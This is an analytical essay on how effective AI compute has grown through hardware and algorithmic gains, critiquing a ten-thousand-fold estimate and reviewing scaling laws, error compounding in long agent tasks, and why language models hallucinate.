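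Hardware and algorithms are therefore not independent factors, although researchers often treat them that way. Genewein and colleagues, for example, multiply separate growth rates for each. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With 100 units of compute, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer buys more compute.

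Multiplying compute by the efficiency gain can still give the right total for the largest models, if researchers measure that gain at the same scale and against a fixed older method. But it cannot show how much progress would have happened without the extra chips. A developer who kept using 10¹⁶ FLOP would have missed most of the 3,360-fold gain. For the same reason, the past rate of algorithmic progress may not continue if compute stops growing.

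Some evidence suggests that scale doesn't explain everything. Ho pointed out in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was probably the reason. Forethought adds that larger training runs could make new kinds of algorithm worth finding, so past gains at a fixed scale may not predict future ones well.

Estimates of hardware and software progress can also overlap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay by a writer who disclaims expertise in training language models, gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60% of their peak speed. The company buys more chips, and coordinating them cuts the figure to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. Counting the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain while also counting the new chips at full value would count the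 same improvement twice.

Another example in the essay is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost about 600 times less than training GPT-2 had seven years earlier. The essay's rough breakdown is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. The three software factors multiply to 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is slower than most of the published estimates, as one would expect for a small model if the largest gains appear only at scale.

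### What a single multiplier hides

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he also sees signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models with different combinations of publicly documented model-building methods and public collections of training text, both from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer model designs 3.7-fold.

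Their combined improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is again less than the product of the separate gains, which would be 44-fold. Data quality may matter less at the frontier, because large models can absorb more poor text than small ones and need far more text in total. The results also depend on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on plain web pages when tested on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, but they might do better on a programming test.

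Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, also inflates the gain. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from while using 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but it does not by itself let a developer train a better model than any before it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes known distilled models from its main estimate for this reason. Including them changes the result only slightly, to about fivefold a year, though developers often do not disclose whether a model is distilled.

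Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems, is harder to measure because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times more training compute. These models also use more compute for each answer, so part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to inference. The gains from post-training may also depend on scale. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. However, nobody has measured how the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

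*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better software cut the cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a difficult science test by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate comes from a small group of freely available models over a short period. It doesn't directly measure progress in training, but it matters to anyone who wants to run a model several times and compare the answers.

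Gains also differ between abilities. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems, the shared efficiency gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra led its overall capability and mathematics indexes but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks in ways that do little for other work, which makes the measured efficiency gain larger than the gain users experience.

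None of these studies measures reliability. Gundlach and colleagues use loss, which averages a model's errors over a large body of text, so a rare but serious mistake barely changes it. The benchmark studies use average scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses only each model's overall score on each benchmark, leaving out the results on individual questions.

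## Where the ten-thousand-fold figure comes from

The ten-thousand-fold rise in effective compute is an extrapolation, not a measurement. *AI's Reliability Gap* took an estimate of about tenfold growth per year from *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, and extended it over four years (10⁴ = 10,000).

The essay counts from the launch of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and appeared around mid-2026, only about three and a half years later. Tenfold annual growth over that time gives about 3,200-fold. The essay mentions "large uncertainty bands in both directions" when it introduces the figure, but its conclusion omits this caveat and says that the "effective compute stock of AI chips" rose about 10,000 times. A reader could easily take this to mean 10,000 times as much hardware, but about half of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from better algorithms.

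### Three growth rates multiplied together

Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth rates:

- 1.5-fold for the computing power that a dollar buys, a trend they trace back six decades
- 2.5-fold for spending on AI hardware over the last decade
- 3-fold for the efficiency of algorithms

They attribute the tenfold rate to Epoch AI in the main text, but they show the calculation in a footnote. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 as a "conservative estimate". The rounding matters because 11.25-fold annual growth compounds to about 16,000-fold in four years, rather than 10,000-fold. They also warn in the footnote that the uncertainties compound, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

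The threefold gain in efficiency comes from older studies, including work on how much compute a model needs to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The paper also cites the newer sixfold estimate from combined benchmarks but leaves it out of the calculation. Using it would have given 22.5-fold growth a year, or about 256,000-fold in four years.

Genewein and colleagues give no source for the spending factor. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reported that the cost of training frontier models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and the spending factor is the midpoint of that range. Genewein and colleagues also link their two hardware factors, which multiply to 3.75, to the roughly fourfold annual growth of the largest training runs. It is therefore unclear whether the tenfold rate describes single training runs or the world's stock of chips.

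### Rebuilding the number

The figure can be reconstructed from estimates of chip sales and algorithmic progress, without the paper's hardware factors. Computing power from all the major chip designers grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. If algorithms improved threefold a year, effective compute grew 9.9-fold a year, or about 9,600-fold in four years. That is about 119-fold growth in computing power multiplied by 81-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency.

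The chip records roughly support the first of these numbers. They add up to 0.3 million H100e at the end of 2022 and about 33 million by mid-2026, about a 110-fold increase. This somewhat overstates the growth, because the records leave out chips sold before 2022.

Ten thousand is therefore a fair central figure for the stock, but it is sensitive to the annual rates, since doubling the rate multiplies the four-year total by 16. The table shows totals for other plausible rates.

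| Physical compute, growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× (all major chip designers) | 1.1× (Whitfill's low estimate) | 3.6× | about 170× |
| 2.3× (Nvidia chips since 2019) | 2× (close to Gundlach and colleagues) | 4.6× | about 450× |
| 2.5× (recent chip sales) | 3× | 7.5× | about 3,200× |
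| 3.3× | 3× | 9.9× | about 9,600× |
| 5× (largest training runs) | 3× | 15× | about 50,000× |
| 3.3× | 6× (combined benchmarks) | 19.8× | about 150,000× |
| 3.3× | 10× (Ho's best guess in 2026) | 33× | about 1.2 million× |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the algorithms. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in chips is 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, which compounds to between 53-fold and 283-fold over four years, about a fivefold spread. For algorithms, the study behind the threefold estimate gives an interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, which compounds to between 10-fold and 1,600-fold, a 150-fold spread. Other studies give estimates outside that yearly interval.

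A claim of ten-thousand-fold growth could describe slow growth over a long time or very fast growth over a short one, so the period matters as much as the rates. At 2.3-fold a year, Nvidia's chips alone would multiply about 4,000-fold in ten years, even without better algorithms. Effective compute growing tenfold a year would rise ten-billion-fold in the same decade.

### A check against capability

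The capability scale of Ho and colleagues provides a rough check. GPT-5 was released about 2.4 years after GPT-4 and scores 1.05 points higher on the scale. Their formula implies that a developer using a fixed method would need exp(1.05/0.168), or about 520 times, as much training compute to produce the same improvement. That is about 13.5-fold a year, reasonably close to tenfold. The formula is uncertain, so this estimate is too.

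Researchers infer the efficiency gain from improvements in capability, so slower improvement would have produced a lower estimate of effective compute. This is a problem for the suggestion in *AI's Reliability Gap* that capability has improved less since 2022 than one might expect from so much additional compute. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a ten-thousand-fold increase in effective compute should add only about 1.5 points, or one and a half times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The essay itself accepts that benchmark scores rise roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially.

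The essay's comparison with reliability does not have this circularity, because no measure of reliability goes into the estimate.

### What one model received

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Four years at that rate give 625-fold growth. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 625 times as much is about 1.25 × 10²⁸. The Colossus 2 data centre, running at 40% of its peak speed, would need about four months to do that much computation.

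No known model has come close to the 50,000-fold growth that the trend implies. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4's. Multiplying this by an 81-fold gain in efficiency gives growth of about 2,000-fold. Developers seldom disclose their training compute, so some newer models may have used much more than Grok 4.

The documented increase in raw compute for a single model is about 25-fold, and even that came with new methods and data. The ten-thousand-fold figure therefore gives the misleading impression that developers have tested scale to an extreme and found that it does not make AI reliable.

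### Similar figures for other quantities

Another well-known ten-thousand-fold figure describes the raw compute of a single future training run. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. GPT-4's training compute exceeded GPT-2's by a similar factor. The projection excludes algorithmic progress and covers about seven years from GPT-4's release. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow about 20-million-fold over that period.

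Epoch AI reached the projection by estimating the largest run that each of four possible bottlenecks would allow:

| Bottleneck | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in steps that must happen one after another | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

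Epoch AI expected electricity to become the limit first. It estimated what would be technically possible and noted that developers would have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. The factor is smaller mainly because the starting point is later. *AI in 2030* assumed that training runs would keep growing four- to fivefold a year while the installed capacity of leading AI chips grew 2.3-fold a year. Runs can outgrow capacity for a while because one frontier run occupied only about 2.5% of it. If runs grew 4.5-fold a year, a single run would need all of the world's capacity after about five and a half years.

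In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now works at Microsoft, forecast "another 1000x increase in effective compute" by the end of 2028. The essay appeared in April 2026, so the forecast implies growth of about 12.6-fold a year.

It is unclear whether the forecast includes gains from better algorithms. Elsewhere in the essay, Suleyman uses "effective compute" to mean the calculations that a computer actually completes during training, rather than its theoretical peak. By that definition, better algorithms do not increase effective compute, and physical compute would have to grow far faster than any of the trends above to meet the forecast. But Suleyman also cites research finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. If the forecast includes this gain, physical compute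 would have to grow only about 4.5-fold a year, close to the recent trend for training runs.

In an early version of their paper, Genewein and colleagues also projected that effective compute would grow 10,000-fold between 2026 and the end of the decade if progress continued at its recent pace. *AI's Reliability Gap* gives the same figure, but their projection was for a period that had only just begun.

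### Does training efficiency apply to every chip?

The ten-thousand-fold figure applies an efficiency gain measured in training to all the world's AI chips, many of which run finished models for users. Whether this is valid depends on the definition of effective compute.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, contains a formal definition:

C(t) = Q(t) × S(t)

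Here C is effective compute, Q is the usable stock of computing hardware in FLOP per year, and S is software efficiency, or the number of "effective" operations that each physical operation is worth. S usually equals 1 at the start of a simulation. *GATE* then describes how effective compute changes over time:

change in C = (growth rate of S) × C − (depreciation rate) × C + I × H × S

In the last term, I is spending on new chips and H is the computing power that a dollar buys. Better hardware therefore affects only new purchases, while better software increases the effective compute of every chip in service. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and is about to buy 20 more. If software efficiency triples, the existing stock becomes equivalent to 300 units before anyone installs a new chip. If computing power per dollar triples, the same money buys 60 new units and the total rises to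 only 160.

By this definition, it is correct to multiply the stock by software efficiency. But the hardware factors that Genewein and colleagues use correspond to I × H, the computing power bought each year, not to the stock Q, which can grow at a different rate. An estimate of chips in service avoids this problem.

The definition also assumes that one number, S, applies equally to training and inference. *GATE* acknowledges that this is a simplification. It tracks the size of the largest training run separately from the total stock. It also lets inference compute substitute for training compute, but less effectively. In one example, running a model with 100 times as much compute has the same effect as training it with 10 times as much. If a task is far beyond a model's ability, more inference compute will not be enough.

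Efficiency gains for training and inference can differ considerably. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain one reason in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Training compute depends on model size and the amount of data, and developers get the best results by increasing the two in proportion. If a new method reaches the same capability with a ninth of the training compute, the model can be a third of the size and learn from a third of the data. Running it then takes a third as much compute, so a ninefold gain in training is only a threefold gain in inference.

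By this reasoning, a threefold annual gain in training efficiency would mean only about a 1.7-fold annual gain in the efficiency of running models. Over four years, that gain would be ninefold instead of 81-fold. Effective compute for serving users would have grown about 1,100-fold, so the ten-thousand-fold figure would be much too high for the compute used that way.

GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better-scoring model cost about $0.04. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this 500-fold drop as evidence that inference becomes about ten times more efficient each year. But prices can also fall because hardware gets cheaper or profit margins shrink, and developers often use extra compute to train a small model so that it will be cheap to run.

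MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore calculate separate growth rates for training and inference. For training, they multiply 4.5-fold growth in compute by a threefold gain in efficiency to get 13.5-fold growth a year. Including later improvements, such as better prompting and tool use, raises this to more than 30-fold, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic. For inference, they multiply 2.5-fold growth in hardware by a tenfold gain in efficiency, so the number of models of a given ability that the world can run grows 25-fold a year.

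### A separate estimate for the United States

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, also treat training and inference separately. To estimate AI production in the United States, they calculated the amount of computing from data centres' electricity use and the power consumption and speed of different chips, then estimated its value using rental prices. Physical compute grew by about 213% a year in 2024 and 2025, or about 3.1-fold. This is close to the 3.3-fold estimate for the world, although it comes largely from different data.

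For training, they multiplied physical compute by the familiar estimate of algorithmic progress, about 2.8-fold a year. The result grew about 8.8-fold a year, or roughly 6,000-fold over four years if that rate continued. This is the closest outside match to the tenfold rate, but both figures use the same assumption about algorithms, so only the hardware part is an independent check.

For inference, Korinek and McKelvey tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The price per token fell by 97% a year, so a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens. Models had also begun to give answers about 2.2 times longer each year, which reduced the gain to about 16-fold. Spending on inference rose about 2.4-fold a year, so the quality-adjusted output of inference grew about 39-fold a year.

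Korinek and McKelvey multiply the price measure by spending because it already includes the benefit of faster chips. Multiplying it by the growth in physical compute would count better hardware twice. Relative to physical compute, the gain was about 12-fold a year, much more than the threefold gain for training. The 12-fold figure depends on AI companies' profit margins having stayed about the same.

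Training and inference output together grew by about 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025, or nearly 24-fold each year. At that rate, output would grow more than 300,000-fold in four years. The combined rate depends heavily on the assumption that companies divide their compute equally between training and inference, for which Korinek and McKelvey had only anecdotal evidence. A weighted average of their two rates would be about 15-fold a year if 80% of compute went to training, and about 33-fold if 80% went to inference.

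Korinek and McKelvey also caution that higher benchmark scores may not translate into economic value, since models that did well on tests were only starting to become useful across the economy.

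## What theory predicts about scale and error rates

Whether AI's reliability has been disappointing depends on how much a 10,000-fold increase in compute should have improved it. Few researchers would expect errors to become 10,000 times rarer. They usually describe the effect of scale with a power law, in which multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts error by the same proportion. If error is proportional to C^−a, where C is compute, 10,000 times as much compute divides error by 10,000^a.

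| Exponent a | Error divided by | An error rate of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 12.6% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.2% |

These exponents are illustrative and do not come from measurements of how often AI systems fail. Each row shows a proportional reduction in the error rate for the same increase in compute, but a business could build very different things on a system with a 12.6% error rate than on one with a 0.2% error rate.

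The best-established power laws describe loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α

Here L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are constants. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the excess loss, the part above L∞, by 10^−α. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, notes that α is small in many language-model experiments. For example, Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for small Transformers. With that exponent, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would divide excess loss by only about 2.4.

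Even this assumes that the law holds over the whole range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes a power law that holds only between two flat regions. In the first, the model has too little data to do better than a best guess, and in the second, loss levels off at its floor, L∞. Beren Millidge writes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that clear laws exist only for model size, the amount of data from a fixed source, and loss on that same kind of data. "Scaling" now also includes better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which those laws do not cover.

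### The Scaling Paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws show impressively steady progress but very poor returns. His main example is a graph from OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, in which loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that halving the loss again would take another millionfold increase. Loss in the graph is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy, defined as one divided by the loss.

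In Ord's view, better algorithms do not improve how error rates scale with compute, because they reduce the compute needed by a constant factor without changing the exponent. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support this, although switching from the LSTM to the Transformer did improve the exponent.

The figure of a million depends heavily on how one fits the curve. OpenAI's formula had no floor, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the floor can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. If the exponent were 0.1 instead of 0.05, halving the loss above the floor would take about 1,000 times as much compute.

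Halving the loss is also different from halving the number of mistakes. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next. When it falls from 6 to 3, the typical probability of the correct token rises from about 0.25% to about 5%, a 20-fold increase. Loss is therefore of little direct use for predicting how often a finished system will get a task wrong.

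A common reply to the paradox is that small reductions in loss can have large practical value. *How scaling changes model behavior*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, suggests that the last few tokens a model gets wrong may matter disproportionately. For instance, a single wrong token can ruin a long calculation while hardly affecting the average loss. Ord accepts that real-world effects may scale much better than technical measures of quality, and that a company might profit even from very inefficient scaling.

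Evidence on how value grows with capability is scarce. A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* considered the simplest assumption, that a task twice as long is worth twice as much, but thought it implausible. If it held, value would grow more slowly than compute whenever doubling the task length took more than twice the compute.

### Why accuracy follows an S-curve

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, accuracy on a benchmark tends to follow an S-curve. It cannot go below the score from guessing or above 100%, and it rises fastest in between, when the model is learning to solve questions of middling difficulty. If guessing scores nothing, the usual formula is:

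accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₀ + c₁ ln C))

The constant c₀ sets where the rise occurs and c₁ sets how steep it is. Under this formula, the odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow in proportion to C^c₁. Near the top of the S-curve, where accuracy is high, the error rate is almost exactly one divided by the odds, so it falls as the power law C^−c₁.

Suppose c₁ is 0.25, so that 10,000 times the compute multiplies the odds by 10:

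| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain (percentage points) | Errors divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 9.9 |

For the model that starts at 99% accuracy, the error rate falls about tenfold, from 1% to roughly 0.1%. This is a larger proportional reduction than for the model that starts at 50%, but it is barely visible on a graph of accuracy. A flattening benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that reliability has stopped improving.

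Accuracy could still have stalled if the curve levels off below 100%. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, with a curve that rises from 25%, the score from guessing, to a ceiling estimated from the data. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) also allows for a ceiling below 100%, and for accuracy that stays flat until the model reaches a certain scale. If the ceiling is 97%, no amount of compute will bring the error rate below 3%. Results from models that score 60% can hardly show whether the ceiling is 97% or 99.9%, a thirtyfold difference in the lowest possible error rate.

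Forecasts from these curves have a mixed record. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted accuracy for training runs up to 6.7 times larger than those used for the fit, with an average error of under three percentage points. That is useful for predicting a score of 70%, but a three-point error would exceed the entire error rate of a model near 98%. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published results relating loss to task performance and found a close fit to a simple trend only 39% of the time. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

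### A yardstick for capability

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. The index is a rescaled, regularly updated version of the capability scale that Ho and colleagues developed. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Models score higher by doing well on harder benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, explains that the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

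Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning models use more inference compute and different training methods, so the faster rate does not measure the effect of scale alone.

A gain of 14 points on the index does not correspond to a fixed reduction in errors. Epoch AI shows that the benchmarks' S-curves differ in steepness, so the same gain can greatly improve results on one benchmark while barely changing them on another. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the index also takes each model's strongest result across different settings. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but someone who uses other settings may get worse results.

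### How small errors compound

Small error rates matter much more in long tasks than in single questions. If an agent must get every step right and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ, where p is its chance of getting each step right. This is the same formula as for pass^k, with steps in place of attempts. At 99% per step, the agent has about a 50% chance of completing 70 steps, and raising that to 99.9% gives it about the same chance of completing 700.

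Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chosen probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |

A model that gets each step right 98.9% of the time completes a 64-step task about half the time. Raising its accuracy per step to 99.5% doubles that length to 128 steps, and the next doubling takes a gain of less than 0.3 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can appear to slow on single-step benchmarks while the length of the tasks models can complete grows exponentially.

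But these gains look small only because they are in percentage points. When errors are rare, task length H is roughly proportional to one divided by the error rate per step, so each doubling of H requires halving that rate, which may be hard. If the error rate falls as C^−a, task length grows as C^a, so 10,000 times the compute lengthens tasks 1.6-fold, 10-fold or 100-fold for the three exponents in the first table.

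High reliability on long tasks also requires a very low error rate per step. To complete 70 steps with 99% probability, an agent can make an error on only about one step in 7,000. A 50% chance of success allows an error rate about 70 times higher.

### The half-life model

The same reasoning applies to time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, like a radioactive atom with a constant chance of decaying. Under this model, the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance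 of completing a two-day task.

Under this model, the horizon at 80% success is about a third of the half-life, at 90% about a seventh, at 99% about a seventieth and at 99.9% about a seven-hundredth. METR had found that horizons were doubling every seven months. Ord calculated that at that rate the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, and each further "nine" of reliability would take about two more years.

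The model fitted METR's early data reasonably well, with one free parameter instead of the two in METR's own curve. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a wider gap than a constant failure rate predicts. Human success rates also fell more slowly on long tasks than the model predicts.

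Ord revised the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis that used a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for humans. The agents' k had changed little as models improved, so progress had come from a lower failure rate throughout the task.

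For the same 50% horizon, an agent's predicted horizon at high reliability is shorter if its failure rate falls during a task than if it stays constant, because more of the failures come early. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes with a constant failure rate, and about 30 seconds with a falling one (a Weibull with k = 0.6). METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer, so Ord considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

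### When steps are not independent

The apparent fall in the failure rate might come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance that an agent gets through each hour without failing, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average success rate is 60% on one-hour tasks and 45% on two-hour tasks. Agents therefore seem to have a 75% chance (45/60) of getting through the second hour, compared with 60% for the first, although the failure rate is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

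Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Zhao used repeated runs to distinguish these possibilities and found no evidence in METR's data that the rate falls. The results suggested that it rises for several leading models, but that inference holds only if the start of a long task is as easy as a short task of the same kind.

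Zhao tested that assumption by giving the reasoning model Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations, each using the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the same steps within a longer task. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25–48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the level for short tasks. Splitting up work can therefore help if someone or something checks the intermediate result.

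Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total, looking up each number in a list supplied with the task, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Models made more errors later when this record contained more errors. Larger models handled long histories better but were just as susceptible to this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh instead of continuing the pattern.

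Self-correction, by contrast, lets agents complete longer tasks than the formula pⁿ predicts. The formula assumes that any error is fatal, but an agent that writes a faulty program can often run it, see the failure and fix it. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the length of task it can complete half the time grows from about 70 steps to about 700. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs, they found that newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes, whereas older ones tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback.

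### Random and systematic error

Extra attempts help with random errors but not systematic ones. A random error varies from run to run, so a model that gets a question wrong once may well get it right the next time. A systematic error recurs on every run, for example because the model has learned something false or misreads a certain kind of instruction.

Voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is used, works well on random errors. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. But if the model gets the same 5% of questions wrong every time, and random errors on the rest bring its average error rate to 10%, five votes reduce that rate only to about 5.1%, and no number of votes can bring it below 5%. Voting can also make errors more likely. If a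 model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote of five lowers its chance of being right to 32%.

Retries have the same limit, and they also need a way to recognise success.

METR's data contain a large systematic component. Zhao reports that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) includes a statistical model that allows for this extra variation between tasks. In the running-total experiments, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the length of the tasks models could complete.

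More inference compute can still remove a systematic error if the model uses it to apply a different method. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so a vote among its answers could not have produced the correct one, 1. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The models read the word as tokens such as "EEP", which makes its letters hard to count without this step.

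### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, also explain why some errors would occur even with perfect training data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so it can serve as a classifier that labels statements above some probability as true. They prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. The classifier can do well where facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, but it has no pattern to use for a person's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one.

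"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from its initial training will give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. A larger model trained on the same text would face the same limit, because its size would not supply facts missing from the text. The result applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training data. A finished product could still avoid false answers by looking up the date or declining to answer.

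Developers have had little incentive to encourage models to admit uncertainty. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer.

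Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in each question. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A model with 60% confidence would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper, tested a simple way to reduce false answers. Each of four leading models answered a question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors on SimpleQA for all four models but also lowered their accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer competing on accuracy alone would have reason not to use this method.

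## Experiments that vary model size and computing budget

Theory does not establish how quickly errors fall as compute grows. Comparing old and new models cannot isolate the effect of compute, because the models also differ in training data, training methods and tools.

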